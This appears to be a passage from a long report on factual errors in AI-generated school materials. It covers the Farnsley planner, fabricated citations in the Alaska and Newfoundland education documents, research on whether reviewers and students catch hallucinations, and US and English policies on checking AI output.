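With one fairly good checker, the chance that an error remains is still close to 50%. To bring it below 5%, a single checker would have to catch more than 97% of the errors. Reducing the number of errors the tool makes helps just as much. If the tool got only 0.2% of statements wrong, the chance of an error would be 18% without any review, nearly as low as with two good checkers.

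The figures for two checkers are too optimistic, because real checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each checker still catches 70% overall. But the errors the first checker misses are mostly subtle, and the second is likely to miss them too, so the chance that at least one error reaches students is 26% instead of 16%. If both checkers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 45%.

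One video in the Taiwan experiment explained meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Its narrator said that DNA copies itself during prophase I, an early stage of the division, but this happens before the division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. If each rater had had an independent 44% chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 1,000 times. Dong and colleagues singled out this case because everyone had missed it, so it isn't typical, but it shows how little extra readers help when none of them knows the subject.

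The AI system caught the error that the 12 people missed. A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, so software may sometimes be more useful than another colleague. Another person can also help if they have different knowledge or a different task. For a planner, a science teacher could compare the periodic table with a published one while someone else compares the map with an atlas.

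Checkers can also influence one another. A second reader who knows that a colleague has approved a page may read it less carefully, and the first reader may also be less careful if they expect someone else to check it later.

### Whether students notice

When the adults miss an error, only the students can still catch it. They usually know less about the subject than whoever made the material, and that seems to matter a great deal.

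Tiffany Wenting Li of Stevens Institute of Technology studied how learners dealt with factual errors from a chatbot. According to Stevens News, the learners saw no need to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they already knew. Li said relying on prior knowledge this way may not work for people who know little about a topic or have wrong ideas about it. Learners new to a topic sometimes assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly, while non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to. If the same is true in schools, errors in AI-made materials will be a bigger problem for students who are still learning English.

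Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identified hallucinations. Only 46% of the usable comments mentioned any kind of verification, and about 30% of those described going back to the same AI model, for example by asking it how confident it was. The other usable comments described judging the answer by how it looked, for instance whether it was illogical, too general or oddly long. That method can catch nonsense, but not a plausible error such as "Kentucky became a state in 1796".

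These students were studying computing at university and had used language models in their courses, so most schoolchildren probably check less. The students also described their own habits, and nobody tested whether those habits work. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) also relies on self-reports, from a course that replaced lectures with weekly tests. Seven of its 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. The true share may be higher, because students don't know about the errors they missed.

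There is less evidence about children. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied 115 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18 who designed their own chatbots. When a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague or inconsistent, the software secretly replaced its replies with fluent but false ones. The study could have measured how many errors children catch, but the researchers did not report such a measure.

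In the study, children of different ages wanted different things from a chatbot. Elementary and middle school students set their chatbots to sound more confident than high school students did. Some middle schoolers built chatbots to give wrong answers, and one of them called such a chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. The older students cared more about whether a chatbot stated its limits. The age groups attended different programmes, so age may not be the reason for these differences.

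Children do not necessarily believe whatever a machine tells them. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of robots that made mistakes, but also research in which children aged 6 to 11 overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants.

Scepticism about AI would not have helped much at Farnsley. The errors reached students in a printed booklet from their school, not in a chatbot's reply, and there is no report that anyone had told them AI might have made the pages. Students who have learned to doubt chatbots can't apply that lesson to a page if they don't know where it came from.

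### What false material does to learning

Students can sometimes learn even when they miss an error, and noticing one can help. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) summarises an experiment with a mathematics tutoring system that compared AI feedback containing errors with no feedback. Participants still learned when all the feedback was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the errors and spent more time on the feedback, which may have made them think harder about the problem. Those who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback.

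This is encouraging, but it probably applies best to material students can test for themselves. Someone who has just tried an algebra problem can find the step that fails in a faulty explanation. But a student looking up the symbol for an element can't work it out by reasoning, so they have to trust the table or find another one.

The participants also found the feedback less useful as errors increased, although that drop did not match how much they learned. So a school can't judge the harm from complaints alone. People may complain about "Venecky", which probably taught nobody a false name for Kentucky, and not mention a misplaced chemical symbol that some students memorised.

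The experiment does not show how long false information lasts, and the researchers called for work on long-term effects. It also does not test what happens when a school corrects an error days later. In other settings, psychologists have found a "continued influence effect", in which people may still rely on false information after hearing that it is wrong. It is uncertain how strong this effect would be for a fact from a school planner, and it might depend on how often students had used the page.

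How well a correction works may also depend on what it contains. Tearing out the faulty pages at Farnsley would prevent anyone from looking at them again. But a student who had already copied something from the periodic table would also need to know which entries were wrong and what the correct ones were.

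## Similar errors in other schools and education departments

The spokesperson for Jefferson County Public Schools called the Farnsley agenda an isolated incident at one school. Cases from elsewhere can't disprove that, since they don't show what other Louisville schools printed, but they can test the underlying assumption that the cause was unique to Farnsley. Since 2023, journalists have found faulty lessons that AI wrote or may have helped make, and invented sources in education documents from two governments.

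### Alaska's resolution on phones

In October 2024 Alaska's education department posted a draft resolution online for the state board of education, which was about to discuss restricting phones in schools. Four of the six sources it cited were scientific papers that did not exist, though the journals named were real. Claire Stremple of the news site Alaska Beacon discovered the false citations and reported them in *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (Juneau Empire, 2024). A link that should have led to a study of phone bans and student performance opened an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

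Bryan Zadalis, a department spokesperson, wrote the draft. Deena Bishop, the education commissioner, then put it into a generative AI tool to look for more sources. Bishop said she noticed the error before the board met and sent its members correct citations. The board adopted the resolution, which came up the day after members heard a presentation on generative AI in education.

The false citations stayed on the website until 25 October, 16 days after the board took up the resolution. The department replaced them only after Stremple asked to see the studies. Zadalis first described them as "placeholders" that staff used while reviewing the final sources. Bishop later said the department had posted a first draft by mistake.

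The corrected version still cited a non-existent 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The link now led to a real study, but that study looked at mental health, not achievement, and reportedly found no direct connection between phone use and depression or loneliness. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented paper, because a checker has to read the study and can't just search for its title.

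Bishop said there was "nothing nefarious" about the mistakes and that they had done no discernible harm. That may be true, since a policy can be sensible even if its references are bad. But board members who relied on the references would have been wrong about how much research supported the policy.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador made a similar mistake in a much longer document, a 418-page plan with 110 recommendations for schools, colleges and universities over the next ten years. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced the plan on 28 August 2025. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at Memorial University, led the work, which took 18 months and cost about $755,000.

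On 12 September, 15 days after the release, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the sources did not exist. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) describes one of them, a supposed 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*. The University of Victoria had made up the film as a sample citation for its style guide. A hurried checker who searched for the title might have found the style guide and taken it as confirmation that the film was real.

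The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, told reporters that the idea of AI involvement was "preposterous". According to VOCM (2025), a local radio station, he said nobody would ask a chatbot for a whole education plan with 450 citations. This argument didn't address the likelier possibility that someone had used AI only for some of the references. Davis also argued that 15 false sources out of 450, about 3%, did not affect the plan's credibility. But 15 was the minimum, and the percentage doesn't show which recommendations, if any, relied on those sources.

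Burke and Goodnough said that committee members and advisory groups had provided significant written input to the plan, but there is no public evidence that anyone was responsible for opening each source. The province's teachers' association, the NLTA (2025), called any suggestion of fabricated references "troubling" and pointed out that teachers had taken part in the process.

After the province changed governments that autumn, the education department acknowledged that AI had generated the inaccurate references. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the province had taken the plan off its website and hired an outside firm to check every reference. Burke and Goodnough said they did not know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". The new minister, Paul Dinn, had argued against commissioning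 the plan while in opposition, so the admission was less awkward for him than it would have been for Davis.

The case also shows the risk of treating such an error as a one-off. A spokesperson for the new premier said that the government was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. Then The Independent found at least four non-existent sources in a $1.6 million health workforce plan that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the province. The government promised strict review and human verification of AI work, and one department committed to reviewing its policies. The two reports had different authors and came from different departments, so it would have been hard to predict the errors in the second by investigating only the first.

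### Lessons in Houston, Colorado and Alpha School

The Alaska and Newfoundland documents were for officials. There is less evidence about classroom materials, and in some cases it's uncertain whether AI was responsible or whether the material contained false facts.

In autumn 2023 the Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, was giving some of its schools centrally written lessons, each followed by a five-question quiz. The television station KHOU 11 confirmed that ChatGPT had written the passage in at least one quiz. Sim Kern, a former teacher and a parent in the district, said the passage had an odd heading and concluding sentences unrelated to the rest of the paragraph. Kern concluded that whoever made the passage had not read it. Kern was a public critic of the district, but the inference is reasonable if the description is accurate. Nobody reported a false fact in the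 passage, so the case is evidence of poor review rather than hallucination.

Houston's superintendent, Mike Miles, replied that the district was already paying teachers to spend half their time reviewing lessons. KPRC 2 (2023) reported that it had hired 25 of the 32 it needed. The district had announced these reviews after a sexually explicit passage appeared in an eighth-grade lesson, though there is no reason to attribute that passage to AI. *Houston Schools' Texas-Imposed 'High Quality' Curriculum Is Crap With A Capital CRAP*, an article on the political site Wonkette that is openly hostile to Miles, reports that a spokesperson called the passage an "isolated human error". It also quotes a *Houston Chronicle* report from later that month that teachers and parents had complained of frequent errors in the lessons.

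A closer parallel to the Farnsley map appeared in the same week of August 2026. On the first day of school in Montezuma-Cortez, a Colorado district of 2,200 students, school board member Laura DeWitt found a map in the new reading lessons that showed Houston beside the Florida panhandle. Chalkbeat's *Colorado school district rejects controversial reading curriculum because of errors, Texas focus* (2026) reports that she called such mistakes "robot errors". KSJD (2026), a local radio station, quoted her as saying that the slide images "seemed to be largely AI-generated".

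Nobody has confirmed that, and the inference is weaker than at Farnsley, because a careless designer could easily misplace a real city but would be unlikely to invent "Lookoong". Texas had developed the curriculum, called Bluebonnet, and was already paying $8 million to fix thousands of other mistakes in it.

The board voted 4–3 to drop Bluebonnet, and schools stopped using it on the third day of term. Besides the map, members objected to the focus on Texas and to the lack of any public review or check against Colorado's standards. The superintendent, Eddie Ramirez, had signed an agreement that included Bluebonnet but told the board he hadn't noticed it there. Chalkbeat reports that he had assumed a lawyer had vetted the document. At Farnsley, the school and the district's printers may each have assumed that the other had checked the agenda.

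Alpha School, a network of private schools, uses software for most of its academic teaching, and AI-written lessons are central to its business. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported in early 2026, based on leaked documents and interviews with former employees, that the company's AI was producing faulty lessons. According to the company's own documents, these lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) describes illogical multiple-choice questions and includes a statement in which Alpha "strongly disputes" the report as inaccurate and misleading. An Alpha spokesperson told Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that its learning scientists were constantly "poking holes in everything" to improve it.

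These accounts are compatible. A company that looks hard for faults will document the ones it finds, and if those documents leak, it will look worse than a company that never looked. The word "sometimes" also doesn't specify a frequency. But students were using the software while the company worked on it, and its use is spreading. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reported that more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform, and that Houston is piloting it at two schools.

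### Whether people catch visible nonsense sooner

| Case | Error | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnsley, 2026 | Garbled labels | A student and his mother | First day of school |
| Montezuma-Cortez, 2026 | Houston near Florida | A school board member | First day of school |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | Invented sources | Journalists | Within 15 days of release |
| Alaska, 2024 | Invented studies | The commissioner, by her account, and later a reporter | Before the board meeting, by her account; otherwise by 25 October, 16 days after it |
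| Houston, 2023 | Incoherent quiz passage | Teachers | Unknown |
| Alpha School, 2026 or earlier | Illogical questions | The company's staff | Unknown |

The two faulty maps went unnoticed for less than a day, and the invented references for up to about two weeks. This fits the idea that visible errors are easier to catch, but four cases with known dates are far too few to establish it, and the difference could have other causes. Hundreds of families may have opened the Farnsley agenda on the first day, whereas few people read the reference list of a 418-page plan. DeWitt was looking through a curriculum that was already controversial.

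The comparison probably understates the gap, because it can include only errors that someone found. If a student planner gives the wrong year for Kentucky's statehood and nobody notices, the table won't include that error.

The plausible falsehoods that reporters caught, in Alaska and Newfoundland, were invented references, which are unusually easy to expose because a journalist can search for the title and confirm with the publisher that the source doesn't exist. None of these cases began with somebody finding a fluent false sentence about history or science in a worksheet. Such sentences might be rare, but it's at least as likely that people seldom look for them.

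Schools and education departments can also be slow to correct errors they know about. Farnsley issued its warning six days after the mother says she emailed the principal. In Alaska, Bishop's account implies that the department left the false citations online for at least 16 days after learning of them. Both institutions acted publicly only after a reporter contacted them, so discovering an error quickly inside a school or department may do little good unless someone is required to act on it.

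### Official channels and unchecked documents

The Louisville district said the agenda fell outside its process for instructional materials, but the other cases give little reason to think that process would have stopped the errors. Houston's quiz came from the district's own curriculum staff, and the Colorado map came from a state-developed curriculum. Alaska's resolution went to a state board, and Newfoundland's plan went through more committees than most textbooks do.

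Official procedures catch false facts only if they include a check for them. Ramirez signed an agreement, Alaska's board voted on a resolution and Newfoundland's advisers contributed text, but none of those tasks required anyone to compare facts with sources. Even expert reviewers can miss invented references. De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026) notes that dozens of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited publications that did not exist, although other researchers had reviewed every paper. Reviewers usually judge a paper's methods and argument, and many presumably assume the authors have checked the references.

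The cases therefore fit the explanation that errors get through when nobody is assigned to check facts, whatever the status of the document. Louisville's management is a weaker explanation, because the same thing happened under very different management. But all of the cases are failures, so they can't show what caused the errors. Thousands of schools may use AI without a fact-checker and never print anything false. To find out how much a checker helps, researchers would have to compare schools with and without one, including schools where nothing went wrong.

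### Why publicised cases cannot give a rate

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the Alaska case. It can list only incidents that someone has discovered and reported, so the number of known cases does not show whether such errors are common or rare.

Absurd errors are almost certainly more likely to be discovered and reported than plausible ones. "Venecky" made a better headline than "1796" would have. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose schools print 100 documents with absurd maps and 1,000 with a plausible false date. If the press covers one in 20 of the maps and one in 1,000 of the dates, the public will hear about five maps and one date. Readers would conclude that AI mostly makes ridiculous mistakes, although the false dates were ten times as common.

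The number of cases is also hard to define. A faulty slide in a shared curriculum counts as one case, however many classrooms use it. The Houston district adopted Bluebonnet in June 2026, shortly before Montezuma-Cortez did. Its students may therefore have seen the same map, which puts Houston in the wrong state. Some cases may not involve AI, and readers may blame other AI errors on human carelessness.

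The number of AI-made documents is even less certain. The United States has more than three million public school teachers. If 60% of them use AI, as in the Gallup survey, and each makes only ten documents a year with it, the total is nearly 20 million. A handful of scandals is consistent with almost perfect accuracy at that scale, but also with a million undiscovered errors. Many of these documents are used only briefly, in one classroom. *Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes tools that rewrite articles for different reading levels and generate practice passages for phonics lessons. Nobody keeps a central count of what these tools produce.

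Estimating how often school documents contain errors requires a sample chosen before anyone knows which documents have them. The Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and researchers at Utrecht University took this approach to measure how often publications by researchers at Dutch universities cite non-existent sources. A school district could do the same by picking 100 planners, worksheets and newsletters at random and checking every claim in them. If it found no errors, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of its documents contained errors its checkers could detect.

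The sample should include documents that people wrote without AI, because those documents contain mistakes too. Without that comparison, a district might learn how often its materials are wrong but not whether AI made them worse.

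## What schools and education authorities now require

### Louisville before and after the agenda

In spring 2026, the Louisville district's technology leaders told WDRB how they were introducing AI. Teachers were using AI tools built into Google Classroom, which they already used every day, to write quizzes, outline lesson plans and address common misconceptions. William Pierce, who helps shape the district's use of classroom technology, said tasks that once took hours could now take minutes.

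The district had launched a task force on generative AI the year before and belonged to Google advisory councils that gave it some say in what the company developed. Its chief information officer, Eric Satterly, said the district wanted to "keep humans in the loop".

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person takes part in a process that software could otherwise run alone, but the phrase doesn't specify what that person has to do. If AI made the Farnsley pages, there were humans in the loop throughout, because somebody typed the request, somebody put the pictures in the planner and district staff printed it. Requiring a human in the loop would have helped only if that person had a specific task, such as reading every label before the file went to the printer. WDRB's report doesn't describe any such task.

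Jefferson County Public Schools also gives all staff access to Google's Gemini, which it describes to them as a "collaborative partner" whose use "aligns with district policies", with no warning about mistakes. Lincoln Public Schools (LPS) in Nebraska gives its staff the same tool but adds a weak, though easy, safeguard by warning them that Gemini sometimes returns incorrect information "with great confidence". LPS expects employees to verify Gemini's output before using it in their work.

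After the incident, the district promised to reinforce its existing expectations for reviewing materials. Its statement to WDRB also mentioned "improving processes where needed" and helping schools with quality control. These steps could lead to a procedure with a named person and a deadline, but the district had announced none by early December. No written district rule on checking AI output has become public either, so it is unclear whether anyone at Farnsley broke one.

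Jefferson County Public Schools had a safeguard available. According to its web page *Materials Production*, the district's in-house print department offers free editing and graphic design, charges schools only for materials, and produces maps and handbooks. An editor who looked at Farnsley's map would almost certainly have stopped it.

But the editing is optional. On the department's online storefront, Jefferson County Public Schools offers a "Print From My Digital File" option for customers who are ready to print. Farnsley designed its own agenda, so it may well have sent in a finished file, though nobody has said whether it asked for an editor.

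### Kentucky's advice to schools and its rules for state employees

Kentucky lets each district decide how much AI to use. The Kentucky Department of Education calls its technology master plan for 2024 to 2030 "a regulation by reference", meaning that a state regulation adopts the plan and gives it legal force. The plan's passage on AI calls for encouraging safe and responsible use while "ensuring humans remain in the loop". An instruction to encourage something would be hard for a district to violate, and neither the department's summary nor Louisville clearly defined what "in the loop" means.

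The department's November 2026 web page on AI contains no direct instruction to check output for accuracy. Its firmest instruction is never to share personal or confidential information with public AI tools. Its only recommendation on the quality of output is that staff become familiar with AI so they can weigh its benefits and drawbacks.

According to the introduction to a separate Kentucky guidance brief, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, schools should treat AI like other new technologies because singling it out creates unnecessary anxiety. After the incident, the district similarly said that staff should verify information from any source. This approach works for many technology decisions, but it leaves out the extra checking that a generated map needs compared with a published one.

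Many districts have gone further than the state requires. In December 2025, the Kentucky Department of Education's *AI in Action Across KY* reported that 140 districts, or 80%, said they had an "intentional AI plan". The districts supplied this information themselves, and a plan might deal only with cheating, privacy and which websites to block. By then, the state had also updated a model policy on acceptable use through the Kentucky School Boards Association.

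Access appears to have been a major concern at a 2025 meeting of district technology chiefs, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Feedback from 2025 KY K-12 CIO Summit regarding AI*. At one discussion table, only one district had opened AI tools to both staff and students. The others restricted them to staff, which does not prevent errors in the materials staff make with them. Another table mentioned the difficulty of finding someone to train teachers.

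Kentucky is much stricter with its own employees. The Commonwealth Office of Technology's policy *CIO-126* (2025), in force since 6 October 2025, requires a person to review AI output for accuracy before anyone acts on it or distributes it. State employees may not use the output verbatim, assume it is accurate or treat it as their only source. They must add a clear disclaimer every time they use AI, and they can lose their jobs for breaking the policy.

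The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, a state law in force since March 2025, also requires state departments, agencies and administrative bodies to tell the public when they use AI to produce information that citizens can access.

Neither the policy nor the law mentions school districts. The policy covers the executive branch and any other agency that uses infrastructure or services managed by the state technology office. That could arguably include some school systems, but there is no report of anyone applying the policy to one.

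A state employee who had generated the Farnsley map and published it without reading it would have broken the rules on review and verbatim use, and also the rule on disclosure unless the map carried a disclaimer. The education department has adopted its own AI policy based on the state technology office's, so the officials who advise schools probably work under stricter rules than the schools do.

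The state policy is an imperfect model because it requires agencies to have procedures that ensure no AI system "contains factual errors". No procedure can guarantee this for a language model or an image generator, and employees who see that they can't meet one requirement may take the others less seriously.

### Advice and binding duties elsewhere

By August 2026, 37 states had published official guidance on AI in schools, according to Gecker and Bynum. Ballotpedia had counted 27 a year earlier, though the two counts may use different definitions. Ballotpedia describes the guidance it collected as voluntary. California's guidance states that it is "in no way, required to be followed".

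The Illinois legislature required the state board of education to write guidance on AI, but the guidance does not bind schools. Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026), delivered on 30 June 2026, describes itself as a resource for districts. It recommends "trust but verify" routines for teachers who use AI for planning, feedback and communications, and warns them not to assume the results are accurate. This is sound advice, but "verify" could mean anything from rereading a page to looking up each fact.

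England's Department for Education took a broader approach in a policy statement first issued in 2023. Under it, people and their organisations remain responsible for the quality and content of any plan, policy or document they produce, whatever tools they use. This would clearly include a student planner. The statement is also guidance rather than law, and holding people responsible for errors doesn't give them a way to find them.

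Utah has gone further by requiring every district to have a policy. Its legislature passed the law, HB 273, on 6 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the Utah Legislature's *Title 53G Chapter 7 Part 14 Section 1402*, districts have until July 2027 to adopt their own policy, and the state board's model policy becomes the default for any that do not. The section also requires districts to train staff on the policy, ensure that each school complies and review the policy at least every two years.

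These duties fall on districts, and their effect on a document like the Farnsley agenda would depend on what each policy requires of staff. Wallgren (2026), in *New Utah law aims to curb technology and AI in classrooms*, says the law mainly aims to reduce screen time for younger students and control how students use AI. One provision requires teachers to explain what AI use they allow on each assignment. A district could take these duties seriously and still give little thought to the office staff who put together a planner.

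Some districts have rules that apply directly to employees. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* requires all staff to cite or disclose their use of generative AI and to make sure that someone has critically evaluated the content for bias, hallucinations and quality. Staff may use only approved tools, and the district warns that its approval covers privacy and security, not the quality of the output. Without that warning, an employee could easily assume that a tool on an official list produces reliable facts.

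A school district in Tennessee has the most specific wording on accuracy. Its policy, *4.710 Artificial Intelligence*, makes staff responsible for all AI-assisted work and instructs them to "Verify facts, dates, citations, and any numbers before use." Teachers must also review AI-generated materials for accuracy.

### Bans on student use

Several districts have instead restricted AI itself. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reported growing public concern about AI in schools while districts were asking for more resources to introduce it safely. New York City banned student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, but days before classes began, some details were still unclear, including which tools the ban affected (Chalkbeat, *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*, 2026).

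Chicago Public Schools dropped a plan to give high school students Gemini this school year but kept an AI-assisted reading and writing tool for younger children (Eng, 2026, *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*). In October, the school board in Frederick County voted 6–1 to restrict classroom AI in every grade. The vote came only weeks after the district introduced Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026).

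A ban on student-facing AI would not have prevented the Farnsley errors, because students saw "Venecky" on a printed map. Such bans address other worries, such as children relying on software to think for them. If a district bans chatbots for students but lets staff use them without review, its students can still receive AI errors and may be less likely to suspect them.

### Training that shows the faults

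Some districts are trying to change how staff view AI output. Teachers and principals in Charleston gasped and laughed when an AI tool labelled Egypt "Sopth" during a session that was part of a longer programme, Gecker and Bynum reported. South Carolina has no state guidance, so the 50,000-student district hired outside help in 2025, wrote a policy with input from teachers, students and parents, and then began training. Its course for students advises them to "Always verify any factual information" from generative AI. After the summer training, one high school teacher planned to use examples of hallucinations and bias in a research class.

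Utah has trained far more people. Matt Winters, whom the state board named its AI education specialist in 2024, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's public school instructors. The training starts with how AI works, including why it hallucinates. A separate eight-person team gave more than 150 sessions across the state with a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider. If the grant covered all the sessions, each cost at most about $3,300, roughly the cost of printing Farnsley's agenda.

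No published evidence appears to show that this kind of training makes school staff check AI output more carefully, and attendance figures don't measure whether it does. The raters in Taiwan missed most of the planted errors despite a warning, so awareness alone may not achieve much. A district could test its training by asking staff to check a worksheet with several planted errors before the course and a similar one a few months later.

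The map demonstration uses errors that nobody could miss, so some teachers may conclude that AI mistakes are easy to see. It also works only if the chatbot fails. An instructor who used one of the three chatbots that drew accurate maps for Gizmodo might persuade teachers that AI is reliable. A fluent page of local history with three wrong dates would be less entertaining, but it would show teachers the kind of error they are more likely to miss.

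### The Farnsley agenda under these rules

The table compares three sets of expectations with what happened at Farnsley, assuming that AI made the pages. The middle column is hypothetical because the policy does not name school districts.

| Question | Kentucky's web page for schools | Kentucky's policy for state employees | Chicago's guidance for school staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a planner's reference pages? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, if a state employee made them | Yes |
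| Does it name a checker? | No, only "humans" | No, only "human review" | The staff using AI must ensure that someone evaluates the content |
| Does it require a check against a source? | No | No, but AI can't be the only source | No |
| Does it require disclosure? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the check have to come before printing? | No | Before anyone acts on the output or distributes it | It sets no deadline |

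The Louisville district stressed that the errors were in "supplemental pages" outside its process for instructional materials. But a rule about staff use of AI can apply to anything staff produce, so coverage is not the main problem. Ohio's model policy for districts, the Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education*, covers both educational and operational uses of AI, so it would not matter whether anyone regarded the planner as teaching material. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template that schools can adapt, covers teachers, all other staff and third parties.

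The rules are weaker on who does the checking. None of the three requires a second person to check the material, so the employee who made the map could also approve it. LPS asks staff to verify Gemini's output using their "subject knowledge", which suits a teacher writing a worksheet in their own subject better than a secretary assembling a planner that covers several subjects.

None of the three includes an instruction to check facts against an atlas or a published periodic table. The Tennessee policy comes closest, because an unfamiliar date is hard to verify without looking it up.

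Disclosing the use of AI doesn't correct errors, but it can prompt other people to check more carefully. If the file had included a note that AI had made the map, the district's printers or the teachers who handed out the agenda might have checked it. But the person preparing a document can disclose AI use only if they know where its contents came from. Someone at Farnsley might have copied the pictures from a website or an old school file without realising that AI had made them, and so not have known that an AI rule applied.

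A rule about printing avoids this problem because it covers every document, whatever its origin. Print shops don't necessarily check the content. In Little Rock, Arkansas, LRSD's *Print/Mail Center* says its staff are not responsible for proofing what schools submit. Another district's *project procedures* says the shop will print every job as submitted, but also requires a principal or director to approve requests. The system deletes any request that isn't approved within seven days.

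Of these rules, that one would have been the most likely to bring the Farnsley map to a senior person before printing. It could still fail, because a principal can approve a file without opening it, much as the Colorado superintendent signed an agreement without noticing that it included a curriculum. Asking for the checker's name and the source used for each reference page would make careless approval harder.

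### Stricter duties and the time they take

Stricter duties are easiest to justify for documents that a school prints for everyone. Hundreds of students may carry a planner for a year, and checking it before printing is much easier than recalling it. A map of the states, a periodic table, a diagram of the planets and a chart of the moon's phases together contain roughly 180 names and symbols. Someone who spent ten seconds on each could check them all against published versions in about half an hour.

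One objection to requiring a check of every fact is that schools make more than planners. If a teacher generates one worksheet a week for a 36-week school year, each with 20 factual claims, and looking up each claim takes two minutes, checking takes 40 minutes a worksheet and 24 hours a year. If writing the worksheet by hand would have taken an hour, checking uses up most of the time that AI saved. Teachers under such a rule would probably skim the worksheet and report that they had checked it, or stop using AI for worksheets, which people who distrust the tools would welcome.

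The Massachusetts Teachers Association takes that more restrictive view in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026). The union, which has 117,000 members, wants the state to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. It also argues that schools need educators with enough time and resources more than they need another technology product. Its campaign toolkit gives local branches sample contract language and resolutions, including a moratorium on student-facing AI and a policy for approving and using AI tools. In contract negotiations, a union could also bargain for paid time to do any checking that a district demands.

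Kentucky's state employees risk dismissal if they break the AI policy, which gives them a reason to follow it but also a reason to hide that they used AI. In the Louisville district, where some employees told the state auditor that they feared retaliation, a similar threat might discourage the disclosure that the rules rely on.

A more workable rule would base the amount of checking on how many people will use a document and how long they will keep it. A teacher could proofread a five-minute quiz and correct any mistake in class the next day. A handbook or planner for the whole school would need a second reader and a published source for each reference page. This rule would miss some errors in worksheets, which may contain more errors in total, but it would focus limited review time on the documents whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

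States could also take over some of the work. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) argues that states should evaluate AI tools as a service to districts, which would still choose their own products. It cites Louisiana, whose education department already reviews instructional materials for schools. State evaluations would spare districts from repeating the same tests, but even a good tool can produce a page with errors. For reference material, a state could more simply publish one checked map, one periodic table and one chart of the moon's phases for any school to put in its planner.

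## What publishers and sellers of teaching materials have done

A school that buys a map or a periodic table from a publisher is also paying the publisher to check it. Publishers checked textbooks long before generative AI, though they never caught every error. Their checks rely partly on authors knowing where their facts came from, and editors can no longer assume that authors do.

### The checks behind a conventional textbook

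A textbook usually starts with an author who knows the subject and works from sources. A subject editor at the publisher reads the manuscript and questions doubtful claims. Outside reviewers, often teachers or academics, then comment on it. Near the end, a proofreader checks the finished pages, including captions and labels.

About 20 American states add a public review called adoption, in which officials or appointed reviewers examine textbooks and approve a list for schools. Texas law also requires publishers to guarantee that their materials are free from factual error. In 2007 the state's review found more than 109,000 errors in proposed mathematics textbooks, which the publishers then had to fix. Many may have been trivial or repeated, so the total doesn't show how bad the books were.

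| Check | Textbook from an established publisher | Farnsley's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Author who knows the subject | Usually | Unknown |
| Subject editor | Usually | None reported |
| Outside reviewer | Often | None reported |
| Proofreader | Usually | The district offers free editing, but it is unclear whether the school used it |
| Public adoption review | In some states and countries | No |
| Duty to correct errors | Often, under the adoption rules | None reported |

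A school that makes its own planner has to arrange all of these checks itself. A planner bought from a vendor gets only some of them, because planners don't normally go through state adoption.

### Errors in books that people wrote

Textbooks made without AI also contain errors, so it would be unfair to compare AI-made pages with a perfect textbook. The physicist John Hubisz and a team of reviewers spent two years reading 12 popular middle school science textbooks and by 2001 had compiled about 500 pages of errors. One map showed the equator running through the southern United States, and a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt had a caption describing a silicon crystal, errors similar to those in the Farnsley agenda.

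Official approval doesn't always catch errors. In 2010 a Virginia textbook for fourth-graders, *Our Virginia*, stated that thousands of Black soldiers had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. Historians reject this. The author had found the claim on the internet, and the state had approved the book. Carol Sheriff, a historian, noticed the claim when her child brought the book home. Historians who then examined the book for the state found dozens of other errors, including the wrong year for America's entry into the First World War. Virginia later began requiring publishers to certify that qualified experts have checked their books for accuracy.

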